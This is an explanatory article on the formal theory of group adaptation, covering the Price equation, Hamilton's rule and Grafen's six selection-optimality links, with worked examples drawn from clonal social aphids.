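# When a group behaves as one fitness-maximizing agent: the formal theory of group adaptation, from insect colonies to copies of an AI model

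## What it means to call a group an adapted agent

The theory of group adaptation, a part of evolutionary biology, concerns the conditions under which natural selection makes a whole social group, and not just the organisms in it, look built for a purpose. Insect colonies are the standard example. In an ant colony, a queen lays the eggs while sterile workers gather food, tend the brood and defend the nest. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler called such a colony a "superorganism" in 1911, and later writers applied the word to many other kinds of group. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) consider this wider use confusing.

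An ant colony looks designed, but it is not obvious who benefits from the design. An eye benefits the animal that sees with it. A worker ant's jaws cannot serve her own reproduction, because she leaves no offspring. They might serve her mother's reproduction, or that of the colony as a whole. *Group Selection* (Gardner, 2017) recounts that Charles Darwin gave both kinds of answer. In *The Origin of Species*, he pointed out that a cattle breeder who slaughters an animal and finds the meat good can still select for good meat by breeding from the animal's close relatives. Workers' traits can spread through fertile relatives in the same way. In *The Descent of Man*, he discussed human morality, which tends to disadvantage the individual and help the group, and suggested that groups of cooperators had won out over other groups in conflicts over scarce resources.

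When biologists call a trait an adaptation, they mean that selection has shaped it as if for some purpose, and they then argue about what that purpose is. None of this language implies that there is a designer or that the colony wants anything.

### Group selection and group adaptation

Group selection is the part of the change in gene frequencies that comes from some groups reproducing more than others. A group adaptation is a trait of the group that selection has shaped as if to maximize the group's own fitness. The process of group selection can occur without producing group adaptation. For example, if cooperative groups outbreed selfish ones while selfish members outbreed the cooperative members of their own group, group selection is occurring, but the population may still settle on behaviour that does not maximize group fitness.

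For decades biologists argued about group selection and group adaptation together. The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards claimed in 1962 that animals gauge the size of their population and restrain their breeding for its good, and that selection between populations had produced this behavior. His critics, above all George Williams and John Maynard Smith, attacked both claims together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, both men required a group-level adaptation before they would count a group as a unit of selection, although Williams carefully distinguished group adaptations from accidental benefits to a group. Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, complained in 1980 that this criticism didn't apply to his own models, because his groups differed in their output and he had never claimed that they had adaptations. Maynard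 Smith conceded in 1987 that the phrase "group selection" had caused confusion for which he might be partly to blame.

Earlier critics had rejected group selection because they found group adaptation implausible. When group selection was revived, its defenders, including David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober, made the opposite mistake. They argued well that selection between groups matters, but then treated any response to it as group adaptation. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) blame this conflation, along with the lack of usable definitions, for the subject's extremely slow progress. The philosophers Okasha and Paternotte (2012) dispute other parts of that analysis in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, but agree that unclear definitions had slowed progress.

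### Fitness, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

An individual's fitness here means the expected number of its offspring that survive to the next count of the population. A beetle with an equal chance of leaving two or six survivors has a fitness of four.

By that measure a sterile worker scores zero, so her hard work is puzzling. Explaining it requires a measure of relatedness, which is how much more likely than average two individuals are to share genes. Suppose a fifth of a population carries some gene, and three-fifths of the carriers' social partners carry it too. The excess over the average is 0.4, out of a possible 0.8, so relatedness at that gene is one half, the usual figure for full siblings. Clones have a relatedness of 1, and random members of the population have a relatedness of 0. Common descent is the usual cause of this genetic similarity, but relatedness includes similarity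 from any cause.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced inclusive fitness, which adds an individual's effects on its own reproduction to its effects on each relative's reproduction, weighted by relatedness. In a worked example by Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, an animal that keeps to itself has three offspring. If it helps a partner, it has one fewer offspring and the partner has four more. With these payoffs, if the partner is a full sibling, the helper's inclusive fitness is 2 + ½ × 4 = 4, compared with 3 for the animal that keeps to itself. The sum excludes the offspring that the sibling would have had anyway, because the helper did not cause them.

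Hamilton's rule generalises this comparison. Selection favours a social behaviour when rb − c > 0, where c is the cost to the actor, b the benefit to the recipient and r the relatedness between them. With the payoffs above, r must exceed ¼, so selection does not favour helping a first cousin (r = ⅛), because ⅛ × 4 is only half an offspring and the helper gives up one. The rule is uncontroversial for simple additive payoffs like these. When payoffs interact, b and c have to be statistical averages over the population, which can change as the gene spreads, and Kramer and Meunier report a long dispute over whether a rule in that form still explains anything.

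Gardner and Grafen distinguish what selection acts on from what the resulting adaptations are for, and this distinction carries over to groups. Even in a single animal, the two differ. Selection acts on personal reproductive success, since individuals that leave more offspring pass on more genes, but the resulting adaptations function to maximize inclusive fitness. On their account, the individual's design stays the same however much of the selection occurs between groups.

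### The two-level Price equation

In 1972 the geneticist George Price introduced a separate measure of group selection. It starts by giving each individual a p-score, a number based on its genes. In the simplest case, as Okasha and Paternotte explain, the p-score is the frequency of one gene variant within the individual, which is 0, ½ or 1 in an animal with two copies of each gene. The average p-score is then the frequency of the variant in the population. A p-score can also be a weighted sum over many genes, so it can represent the heritable part of a trait such as body size.

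Price's equation for groups of equal size is:

change in mean p-score = cov(group fitness, group p-score) + average within-group cov(member fitness, member p-score)

A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to be high together. Group fitness and group p-score are averages over the group's members, and fitness is measured relative to the population mean. The first term is group selection and the second is within-group selection. Because they want the best case for adaptation, Gardner and Grafen average the equation over chance outcomes, which removes random drift, and assume there is no mutation and no genes that get into more than their fair share of eggs and sperm.

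A population of four is enough to show both terms changing. Suppose each animal carries one copy of the gene, which its offspring inherit unchanged. Carriers (p-score 1) help their partner, with the payoffs already given, and the others (p-score 0) do not.

| Group | First member | Second member | Mean offspring | Mean p-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | helper, 6 offspring | helper, 6 offspring | 6 | 1 |
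| B | helper, 2 offspring | non-helper, 7 offspring | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The population means are 5.25 offspring and a p-score of 0.75. Group A is above these means by 0.75 offspring and 0.25 in p-score, and group B is below them by the same amounts, so the covariance between groups is 0.1875. Dividing by 5.25 to make fitness relative gives +0.036, which is positive because groups with more helpers average more offspring.

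The members of group A do not differ, so the covariance within that group is zero. In group B, the helper is half a unit above the group's mean p-score and 2.5 offspring below its mean output, while the non-helper is half a unit below and 2.5 offspring above, so the covariance is −1.25. The average over the two groups is −0.625, or −0.119 after the division. The two terms add up to −0.083. A head count confirms this, since three of the four parents carried the gene and 14 of their 21 offspring do, a fall from 0.75 to 0.667 even though the group with more helpers produced more offspring.

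If one group instead contains two helpers and the other contains two non-helpers, the non-helpers have three offspring each. Members of the same group do not differ, so the within-group term is zero, and group selection alone raises the gene's frequency from 0.5 to 0.667.

Hamilton's rule gives the same result as before for each population. In the second, carriers meet only carriers, so relatedness is 1 and selection favours helping, because 4 − 1 is positive. In the first, two-thirds of carriers have a carrier for a partner, which is less than the three-quarters of the whole population who carry the gene. Relatedness is therefore negative, and selection would not favour helping however large the benefit. Gardner treats kin selection and group selection as two ways of dividing the same total. Kramer and Meunier find that most biologists agree, but some do not. A few of those who disagree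 object that groups split, merge and die out at irregular times, which an equation that runs from one generation to the next does not capture.

If some groups happen to contain more animals with healthy livers, those groups will do better, and the between-group term will count part of the resulting change as group selection, even though no animal's liver affects any other animal. Okasha and Paternotte take this problem seriously, because a group's p-score can correlate with its fitness without the group having any effect. The main alternative, contextual analysis, is a regression that registers group selection only when the group's average trait affects a member's fitness with the member's own trait held fixed. But it can register group selection even when every group has exactly the same output.

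Gardner and Grafen choose Price's version because they think "group selection" should name whatever part of gene-frequency change can produce group adaptation, which in their model is the covariance between groups. Okasha and Paternotte weaken that argument by deriving a formal definition of group adaptation from contextual analysis as well. The choice between Price's version and contextual analysis matters a good deal in cases with no social behaviour.

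Another disagreement is over whether a compromise counts as a group adaptation. When within-group and between-group selection oppose each other, a population may settle at an intermediate frequency of helpers. Researchers who use multilevel selection theory often call that a group adaptation if between-group selection was mostly responsible for it. Gardner and Grafen disagree, arguing that an animal's adaptations look contrived for one purpose. For the word to keep its meaning at the group level, they say, a group adaptation has to come from selection that optimizes the group's fitness, not just selection that moves the group partway there. Their usage is stricter, and it has the advantage of requiring anyone who speaks of a group's purpose to name the quantity being optimized.

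### The optimization program

To name that quantity they borrow a device that economists and control engineers use routinely and biologists hardly at all. An optimization program has a strategy, σ, which is what the agent actually does; a strategy set, S, which contains everything it could do; and an objective function, F(σ), which gives each strategy a score. The score is the maximand, the quantity the agent is "trying" to make as large as possible. In symbols:

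σ max F(σ), over all σ in S

Suppose an ant colony can dig a shallow, medium or deep nest, which yield an average of 2, 5 and 4 surviving offspring per member respectively. The three depths are the strategy set, and the expected number of surviving offspring per member is the maximand. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy in the set scores higher, so the medium nest is optimal.

A colony that digs a shallow nest still has this program. The program states a problem and defines what would count as doing well, without implying that anyone has solved the problem or is getting closer. Gardner and Grafen insist on this point because earlier work had often measured something else. Kevin Foster, for instance, had proposed a measure of optimality that divides a group's fitness by that of an ideal group, which gives the shallow diggers 2/5, or 0.4. Whether a trait is a group adaptation depends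 instead on whether selection has been shaping it for the group's fitness. Such a trait is a group adaptation even if it still scores 0.4 because selection has had too little time, while a trait that lifts the group to a perfect score as a side effect of something else is not.

### The group in the agent's place

Gardner and Grafen's 2009 model joins the two halves. In it, a large population is divided into M groups of N members each, and all social interaction happens within groups. A group's genotype is the unordered list of its members' genotypes. It fully determines the group's phenotype, which is everything observable about the group, including its behaviour. The phenotype determines the group's expected reproductive success, up to a scaling factor that is the same for all groups and keeps the population size constant. Groups affect one another only through this factor.

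They then put each group in the position of the agent, so that there are M agents with a program apiece. The group's phenotype, π, is its strategy. The set of all possible group phenotypes, Π, is the strategy set. For the maximand they take the group's expected reproductive success, W, and the program becomes:

π max W(π), over all π in Π

This is the "group as maximizing agent" model. Its first two identifications already make the group an agent of some kind. The third, which makes reproductive success the maximand, is a further choice that Gardner and Grafen admit is largely arbitrary. They picked reproductive success because the literature on superorganisms had always done so, and they leave open that another maximand might suit more groups. Success here means the average number of surviving offspring per member, as in the table above, so a group can score well without ever founding a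 daughter group.

The model is deliberately simple. Phenotypes are hard-wired, generations do not overlap, and members are interchangeable when they are counted, with no division into male and female, young and old, or queen and worker. Twyman and Gardner point out that this excludes the very colonies for which Wheeler used the word.

One can also write down the program even for a herd whose members constantly cheat one another, and every symbol would have a meaning. A match between the program and the way gene frequencies actually change would justify calling the group an adapted agent. Gardner and Grafen test for this match through six logical links that Grafen first worked out for the individual organism.

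## The single organism as a fitness-maximizing agent

The six links come from a project that the Oxford zoologist Alan Grafen began in 1999 and calls "formal Darwinism". It aims to show, starting from changes in gene frequencies, in what sense natural selection makes organisms act as if they were trying to maximize their fitness. Many biologists feel no need for a proof. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes ecology textbooks that assume organisms act this way. Most population geneticists, who work out how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption.

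### Two meanings of maximizing fitness

Part of this disagreement is about what "selection maximizes fitness" means. Population geneticists usually take it to mean that the average fitness of a population rises until it reaches a peak. This happens only in special models. In 1964 Patrick Moran built a model with two gene loci (positions in the genome) in which selection lowers average fitness. Birch explains that offspring inherit new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may be harmful when combined with different genes.

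Competition can also lower average fitness. Suppose a plant gains one offspring by growing tall, but its shade reduces its unrelated neighbours' total offspring by two. If all the plants are short, each leaves four offspring. A tall variant leaves five, so it spreads, and once every plant is tall, each leaves 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. No plant could do better by changing, since a short plant among tall ones would leave only two. Each plant is maximizing its own fitness, but the average has dropped from four to three. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) uses social dilemmas of this type to argue that individual maximization and population maximization are separate subjects.

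Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, argues that when field biologists say an eye has a good shape, they are comparing it with other shapes the same animal's eye could have had, not making a claim about the population's mean fitness. Their comparison varies an individual's phenotype, whereas mean fitness depends on the genetic state of the whole population. A proof that mean fitness can fall therefore doesn't contradict their claim. Grafen's *The formal darwinism project in outline* treats this as a major point of the project.

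The confusion goes back to R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates a rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. For decades geneticists read it as a claim that mean fitness never falls, and rejected it. The theorem is true on the modern reading, which takes it to cover only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes directly from changing gene frequencies. Grafen (2019), in *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?*, regards the theorem as Fisher's own attempt at a formal Darwinism.

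### Turning a population into an agent

The Price equation relates genetic change to the covariance between p-scores and reproductive success. This doesn't imply that individuals must act to maximize their own reproductive success, as Grafen (2002) explains in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*. An animal might increase its own reproductive success by taking food from its siblings, but because they carry many of the same genes, the genes for doing so could decline as a result. The equation describes who reproduced after the fact, and doesn't specify what each individual controlled or could have done instead.

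Grafen therefore adds a model of the possibilities, in which an individual's genotype determines its phenotype. The phenotype and chance together determine its number of successful gametes (the eggs or sperm that end up in surviving offspring). The matching optimization program has the same form as the one for groups, with the individual's phenotype in place of the group's. The maximand is the individual's number of successful gametes relative to the population average, averaged over all chance outcomes.

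Two conditions connect this program to genetics. "No scope for selection" means that the expected change in every gene frequency is zero. "No potential for positive selection" means that no feasible phenotype would spread if a rare variant introduced it. A population of identical, badly designed animals has no scope for selection because its members don't differ, but it has potential for positive selection because a better variant would spread.

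The links, in the form that Gardner and Grafen gave them, are:

| Link | If | Then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | every agent behaves optimally | there is no scope for selection | equilibrium |
| II | every agent behaves optimally | there is no potential for positive selection | stability |
| III | all agents are suboptimal, and equally so | there is no scope for selection | equilibrium |
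| IV | all agents are suboptimal, and equally so | there is potential for positive selection | stability |
| V | agents differ in how well they do | there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every gene frequency equals its covariance with the agents' relative maximand values | change out of equilibrium |
| VI | selection has neither scope nor potential | all the agents are optimal | inference from a stable population to optimal agents |

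In a hypothetical insect species, clutches of three, four and five eggs yield an average of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.1 surviving offspring. Each insect inherits its clutch size unchanged from a single parent. If every insect lays three eggs, nothing changes (link III), but a rare four-egg variant would increase by a factor of 1.2 each generation (link IV). If every insect lays four, nothing changes (link I), and a rare five-egg variant would shrink to 0.875 of its previous share each generation (link II). If half lay three and half lay five, the frequency of the five-egg gene rises from 0.5 to 0.512 in one generation, as the covariance predicts (link V).

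Links I and III hold because, when every agent attains the same value of the maximand, the maximand's covariance with any p-score is zero. If a rare variant has frequency q, its expected change in frequency is q(1 − q) times the difference between its relative fitness and the residents'. That difference can't be positive if the residents are optimal (link II), and it is positive for some variant if they all fall equally short of the optimum (link IV). Link V is the Price equation with the maximand in place of fitness.

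Link VI follows from links IV and V. If there is no scope for selection, then by link V the agents must all do equally well. If there is also no potential for selection, then by link IV they cannot all be equally suboptimal, so they must all be optimal. If either link fails, we can no longer infer good design from stability.

All six links hold for the individual organism, and they hold for every trait at once with the same maximand, which Grafen considers central. Without a common maximand, there would be little reason to speak of one agent. The liver, the heart and the brain should work together as if they shared a goal, whether one gene affects a trait or a thousand do.

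### The assumptions behind the links

The argument rests on these assumptions:

1. Individuals differ in heritable ways that affect their fitness. Without such variation, selection has nothing to work on.
2. Selection is the only systematic cause of genetic change. There is no mutation, and offspring match their parents' p-scores on average. Grafen expects a small, realistic mutation rate to make little difference.
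3. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is fair, so that each copy of a gene has the same chance of getting into a gamete. The genes in question also share one pattern of inheritance.
4. Any better phenotype in the strategy set is available as a variant. Some genetic change would produce it even while the change was rare. Links IV and VI depend on this.
5. The maximand is the right measure of fitness. The number of successful gametes will do if individuals don't affect one another. If they do, inclusive fitness has to replace it.
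6. All individuals face the same problem. Lightning may kill one animal and spare another, but each must have had the same chance of being struck. Otherwise a single program could not represent them all.

No species meets all of these conditions exactly. Gardner and Grafen reply that biologists have still used the theory of individual adaptation with great success, because complications such as genes that bias meiosis in their own favor are exceptions. They want to judge groups by the same standard, so slight competition within a group would not rule out group adaptation.

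### When the best genotype does not breed true

The checklist leaves out one thing that a reader might expect to find on it, namely that the best phenotype can spread through the whole population. The links hold even where it can't. Suppose that a gene has two variants, A and B, and that animals with two copies of the same variant die before breeding. Only the heterozygotes, which carry one copy of each, survive. If A and B are equally common and mating is random, the newborns are as follows:

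| Genotype | Share of newborns | Relative fitness | Frequency of A in the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | ¼ | 0 | 1 |
| AB | ½ | 2 | ½ |
| BB | ¼ | 0 | 0 |

Fitness varies greatly, but its covariance with the frequency of A is zero. The average product of relative fitness and the frequency of A is ½ × 2 × ½ = ½, and the product of their averages is 1 × ½ = ½. Every survivor carries one A and one B, and their offspring are again a quarter AA, half AB and a quarter BB. The frequency of A therefore stays at ½, even though half of each generation dies.

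This causes trouble for one of link V's two claims. The claim about covariance still holds, since the covariance and the change are both zero. But the claim that there is scope for selection whenever agents differ in fitness looks false. Okasha and Paternotte put the case to Grafen, who answered that "scope for selection" covers every possible p-score, including scores that correspond to no actual gene. If each AB newborn has a score of 1 and the others 0, the covariance is 1 − ½ = ½, so a gene carried by exactly those newborns, if one existed, would go from half the population to all of it.

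Okasha and Paternotte think it more natural to count only the genes actually in the population. The disputed half of link V is false on that reading, and Grafen left it out when he restated the links in 2014. Okasha and Paternotte don't claim that either reading is the correct one. The choice makes little difference for a single organism, but it matters more for groups, where they found that the two readings have different implications for group adaptation.

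This case does not contradict link VI, because the population has potential for positive selection. Suppose a new variant, C, gives any carrier the phenotype of an AB animal. While C is rare, nearly all its carriers are AC or BC, all of them live, and its frequency doubles each generation. The population is therefore at equilibrium but not stable in the sense that link VI requires. The standard real example is sickle-cell anaemia, in which one copy of a haemoglobin variant protects against malaria and two copies cause disease. Grafen points out that an allele producing the heterozygote's phenotype by itself would spread in that case too.

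The biologist Peter Hammerstein developed this possibility into a general theory. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop where individuals do as well as they can. Heterozygote advantage would be a temporary stop, but I find no guarantee in the links that the mutation needed to leave it will ever occur.

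Birch notes that the theory preserves individual maximization only by using a strict definition of stability, under which a population held back by its genetics does not count as stable.

A problem also arises in the reverse case, where AA and BB animals are both optimal and AB animals are not. Suppose a population is half AA and half BB. Every animal is optimal, so by link I no gene frequency changes. But with random mating, half of the next generation is AB, and the population is no longer optimal. This can happen because the links concern gene frequencies, and sexual reproduction can recombine the same genes into less fit animals without changing those frequencies.

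### Do individuals maximize inclusive fitness?

The 2002 argument excluded social behaviour. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, brings it in by rearranging the Price equation. In its usual form, one adds up everything that affects an animal's reproduction, including what others do to it. Grafen adds up the effects that each animal causes instead. If actor i changes the reproduction of recipient j by an amount b, the contribution to genetic change is proportional to b times the recipient's deviation from the mean p-score, which can be split in two:

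b(pⱼ − p̄) = r · b(pᵢ − p̄) + remainder

The first part assigns the effect to the actor, weighted by r. If r is the correct relatedness, the remainders cancel or nearly cancel across the population. This leaves a covariance between p-scores and inclusive fitness, and Grafen proves the same kind of links as before, with inclusive fitness as the quantity being maximized.

The proof requires that individuals' effects on reproduction add up. Suppose two animals together raise six extra young, but either alone would raise none. Crediting each animal with all six counts the young twice, and crediting each with three doesn't measure how much difference either one's action made. Grafen concedes that additivity is often unrealistic. One of his defenses is that small effects roughly add up even where large ones don't, so the additive result can still support an approximation.

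Social behaviour also makes it harder to assume that all individuals face the same problem, as Grafen shows with an invented example. In some bees and wasps, sisters start a nest together. A lone female can have two daughters, or she can give them up and help her sister to have four instead of two. If she values her sister's daughters at three-quarters of her own, she gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and loses 2 by helping, so she shouldn't help. But suppose four daughters working together have a 60% chance of starting a nest and two have only a 10% chance. Counted in nests, she gains 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375 and loses 0.1, so she should help. A third daughter is not worth the same as a first, so a female's problem depends on how many daughters her sister already has. Grafen thinks most biologists would reach the right answer, but no general method yet produces it automatically.

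Frequency dependence, where a strategy's success depends on how common it is, raises a different difficulty. Suppose an insect can feed on either of two plants and does better on the less crowded one. Neither choice has a fixed score, so we can't write down an objective function until we know what the other insects are doing. Grafen's proof excludes such cases, and in 2006 he said that nobody had adequately settled how to define inclusive fitness for them in general. Sahotra Sarkar went further in a 2014 paper, arguing that under frequency-dependent selection it is implausible that any quantity closely related to fitness is at a maximum.

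One reply is to score each choice against the current behaviour of everyone else. A population is at a Nash equilibrium when no individual could do better by switching, as when the insects are spread so that both plants are equally good. Birch accepts this as a meaningful kind of individual maximization. But selection may not take a population there. Okasha and Paternotte point out that the standard equations for the spread of strategies do not always lead to a state that resists invasion. In some models, a population settles where its fitness is at a minimum and any nearby mutant can invade.

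Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, look for the conditions under which an individual organism can be treated as maximizing fitness, which seems the right approach. They compare Hamilton's model, Grafen's project and the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies, which are strategies that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses them. Grafen's theorem supports treating individuals as maximizing their inclusive fitness when fitness effects add up and don't depend on how common the behavior is. Outside those conditions, this may still be a good approximation, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

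The genes in a single body can differ in what they are selected to maximize. Grafen gives the relatedness between human sisters as ½ for most genes, ¾ for genes on the X chromosome and 1 for those in the mitochondria, which children inherit only from their mothers. Selection on these sets of genes therefore favours different amounts of help to a sister. Having children does nothing to spread a man's mitochondrial genes. Grafen expects the ordinary genes to prevail, because they are far more numerous and complicated organs depend on many loci working together. Their numbers would then partly explain why an organism behaves as a single agent.

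### What the links establish

Okasha and Paternotte's main objection would stand even if every assumption held. A biologist who expects animals to be well designed presumes that a wide range of phenotypes was available and that genetics didn't stop the best one from taking over. The links establish neither, because they hold even when the strategy set contains only two poor options, and even under heterozygote advantage. They would also hold in a world where genetic obstacles were everywhere and good design was rare.

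Grafen responded that the awkward cases are exceptional, and distinguished links that hold substantively from links that hold trivially because their "if" clause is false. Okasha and Paternotte answer that this distinction can't separate the ordinary cases from the exceptional ones. Agents are either all optimal, all equally suboptimal or unequal, so in any population most of the links hold trivially. They grant that the success of behavioural ecology may show that the awkward cases are rare, but then the justification comes from that success rather than from the links.

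Grafen had already conceded much of this in 2008. He wrote that his results do not show when a population will consist of optimal individuals, or even whether we should expect it to, but he thought they suggested that populations at equilibrium would be at or near optimality much of the time. Birch, however, concludes that the project fails to establish a biologically significant maximization principle. He would rather look for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that those conditions held while a particular trait was evolving.

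The links do not predict good design, as the critics say, but they are still a useful test of whether a proposed agent and maximand fit the way selection works. Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating them as axioms that anything called fitness must satisfy, and link V is a strict one. Suppose that two candidate maximands both predict the change in every possible p-score. Their difference must then have zero covariance with every p-score, including a p-score equal to the difference itself. A quantity that has zero covariance with itself does not vary, so the two candidates can differ only by a constant. Any maximand that passes link V must therefore rise and fall exactly as fitness does.

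## Groups of genetically identical members: social aphids

Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap. For much of the year, females give birth to daughters without mating, and each daughter is a genetic copy of her mother apart from new mutations. In some species, a single female makes her host plant grow a hollow swelling, called a gall, and fills it with copies of herself. Gardner and Grafen found that all six links hold for clonal groups, whose members are all genetically identical. In their mathematics, a clonal group is equivalent to a single organism. An animal's body is also clonal, because all its cells descend from one fertilized egg.

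### Why the links hold for clones

In a clonal group, every member has the same p-score, so the within-group covariance is zero, however much the members differ in fitness. Price's equation loses its second term:

change in mean p-score = cov(group fitness, group p-score)

Suppose clones A and B each make up half of the groups in a population. Groups of A have a fitness of 1.2 and a p-score of 1, and groups of B have a fitness of 0.8 and a p-score of 0. Groups of A are then 0.2 above the mean fitness and 0.5 above the mean p-score, and groups of B are below both means by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so A's share of the groups rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one generation. The ratio of A to B grows by half each generation, which brings A's share to 0.69 in the second generation and 0.98 in the tenth.

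This illustrates link V. Suppose 1.2 is the highest fitness any group could have. If every group is A, gene frequencies don't change (link I), and a rare B clone would lose a third of its share each generation (link II). If every group is B, gene frequencies again stay the same (link III), but a rare A clone would increase its share by half each generation (link IV). Link VI follows from links IV and V, as it does for a single organism.

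Of the links, Link IV depends most on the members being identical. Gardner and Grafen assume that some individual genotype, g*, produces the best group phenotype when every member has it. An aphid with g* founds a group of only g* aphids, so the best group phenotype appears as soon as the genotype does, even if only one group has it. In a group with several genotypes, the best phenotype might require a particular combination of them, which might never occur in a single group.

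The model allows members of a clonal group to do different jobs, such as soldier or breeder, because it counts individuals before they specialize. But they don't have to specialize. Under Gardner and Grafen's definition, a clonal group can be a superorganism even if none of its members is sterile.

### Aphids that never interact

Now suppose that A aphids do better only because they digest sap more efficiently. Each aphid feeds alone, and its neighbours don't affect its fitness. The fitnesses are still 1.2 and 0.8, so the calculation is the same and all six links hold. The cluster therefore passes the test for group adaptation, although it has no organization.

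Okasha and Paternotte use a case like this to revive George Williams's 1966 distinction between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. If selection favours deer that can outrun predators, the herd's average speed rises, and the herd may lose fewer members. But the herd is faster only because selection made individual deer faster. Williams called such a side effect a fortuitous group benefit. The herd would have an adaptation of its own only if it had a feature that evolved because it benefited herds.

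The same distinction applies outside groups. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, Sober and Wilson retell Williams's example of earthworms improving the soil. The worms' guts evolved because they extract food for the worm, so the better soil is a side effect, however useful it is to everything else living there.

Sober and Wilson also answer the problem of the lone feeders. If a zebra's survival depends only on its own speed, they say, a herd isn't a group for running speed. It may still be a group for other traits, such as giving alarm calls. On this view, one has to find out which individuals affect one another's fitness before applying Price's equation, and that step excludes lone feeders.

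Gardner and Grafen accept that group selection, as they define it, has no special connection to social behaviour, and they regard this as a merit of the definition. Their position is consistent, but it makes "superorganism" a weak description, since the term can apply to aphids that do not interact.

In *Beyond society* (2009), the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann propose judging how far something is an organism by how much its parts cooperate and, separately, how much they conflict. The parts of an organism cooperate a lot and conflict very little. The aphids that feed alone don't conflict, but they don't cooperate either, so they don't qualify. Their identical genes remove a reason for conflict but don't give them a way to help one another.

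### Actual and possible p-scores

Clone-mates can also differ in fitness, for example because some get more help than others. Whether this matters depends on whether "scope for selection" covers only actual p-scores, which reflect genes in the population, or every possible p-score. Including every possible p-score made link V hold for a single organism, but Okasha and Paternotte show that it creates a problem for clones.

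Suppose every group in a population is clonal and optimal, and half the members of each group are soldiers that leave no offspring while the other half are breeders that leave two each. Every actual p-score is uniform within groups, so no gene changes in frequency and link I holds. But a hypothetical score of 1 for each breeder and 0 for each soldier does covary with fitness. The average product of fitness and score is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, and the product of their averages is 1 × ½ = ½, so the covariance is ½. If only the breeders carried a gene, it would go from half the population to all of it in one generation.

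On the "possible" reading, there is therefore scope for selection even though every group is optimal, so link I fails. Link III fails in the same way when all groups are equally suboptimal. Links II and IV still hold because they concern new variants, not the scope for selection.

One can build such a score whenever members of a group differ in fitness, by giving 1 to those above the group's average and 0 to everyone else. Okasha and Paternotte use this to prove that links I, III and V can all hold on the "possible" reading only if the members of each group have equal fitness. Repression of competition meets that condition directly, but identical genes don't guarantee it. Their summary table lists link V as holding for clonal groups on this reading, but their proof implies that it also fails if fitness varies both between and within groups, because the covariance between groups then mispredicts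 the change in some possible p-score.

Clone-mates have the same expected fitness if chance decides which of them become soldiers, since any of them might have become one. But if birth order decides, the first-born and the last-born have different prospects from the start. Okasha and Paternotte point out that whether expected fitness is equal depends on which outcomes one averages over.

On the "actual" reading, link V holds for clonal groups if a group's fitness depends only on its genes. But if one gall does better than another of the same clone because it is on a healthier leaf, the groups differ in fitness even though there may be no genetic change for selection to make, and link V fails.

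In biological terms, the "possible" reading covers both the genes a population has now and neutral mutations that might arise. Okasha and Paternotte report that Queller and Strassmann favour judging a unit of adaptation by the selection that actually occurs inside it. Their approach seems sensible for describing a living colony, but unequal reproduction among clone-mates would matter as soon as a mutation made them genetically different.

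### When the links hold for the right reason

Neither reading excludes the lone feeders, whose identical genes give them equal fitness. Okasha and Paternotte therefore add the condition that the links must hold "for the right reason".

They start from the regression used in contextual analysis:

fitness = β₁ × own p-score + β₂ × group p-score + residual

In a population of clonal groups, the two p-scores are always equal, so the regression can't separate β₁ from β₂. Okasha and Paternotte propose imagining that some members' genes are changed so that their groups become mixed, and then running the regression again. The links held for the right reason if and only if β₁, the effect of an individual's own gene on its fitness when the group's average is held fixed, is now zero for every gene tested this way.

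The two clones with fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8 can illustrate the test. There are at least three ways they could come to have these fitnesses. The aphids might feed alone, with A digesting better. They might pool their food and share it equally, with A collecting more. Or A aphids might defend their group, which costs each defender 0.2 and gives every member 0.6 if all of them defend, and proportionately less if only some do. If B replaces one of the four members of an A group, the results are:

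| Way of life | Fitness of each A member | Fitness of the B member | Effect of own gene (β₁) | Effect of group average (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding alone | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Sharing food equally | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Defending the group | 1.05 | 1.25 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The lone feeders fail Okasha and Paternotte's condition, as Williams would want, and the sharers pass. But the defenders fail too, because the B aphid benefits from the defence without contributing to it. This is awkward, since defence spread among the clones because groups that had it did better. The condition picks out groups with a mechanism that equalizes reproduction, which is more than Williams's distinction requires. The last column separates the lone feeders from both other groups, since the effect of the group is zero only for them.

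### Soldiers as a clone's investment

Some aphids defend their groups. According to INRAE's *Social aphids*, these soldiers are commonly nymphs, or young aphids, in the first or second stage of growth. In the species it classes as eusocial, soldiers have different bodies from other nymphs and never become adults. In presocial species, soldiers look like other nymphs and later grow and reproduce.

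In *Pemphigus obesinymphae*, first-stage nymphs serve as soldiers but can still grow into adults. They patrol the gall and nearby leaves, climb onto predatory insect larvae, and stab them with their mouthparts. They delay their growth while they defend the colony. By August, a gall contains about a hundred defenders on average. Abbot, Withgott and Moran (2001), in *Genetic conflict and conditional altruism in social aphid colonies*, put the maximum at about 300, and the species suffers less than half as much predation as aphids that don't defend themselves.

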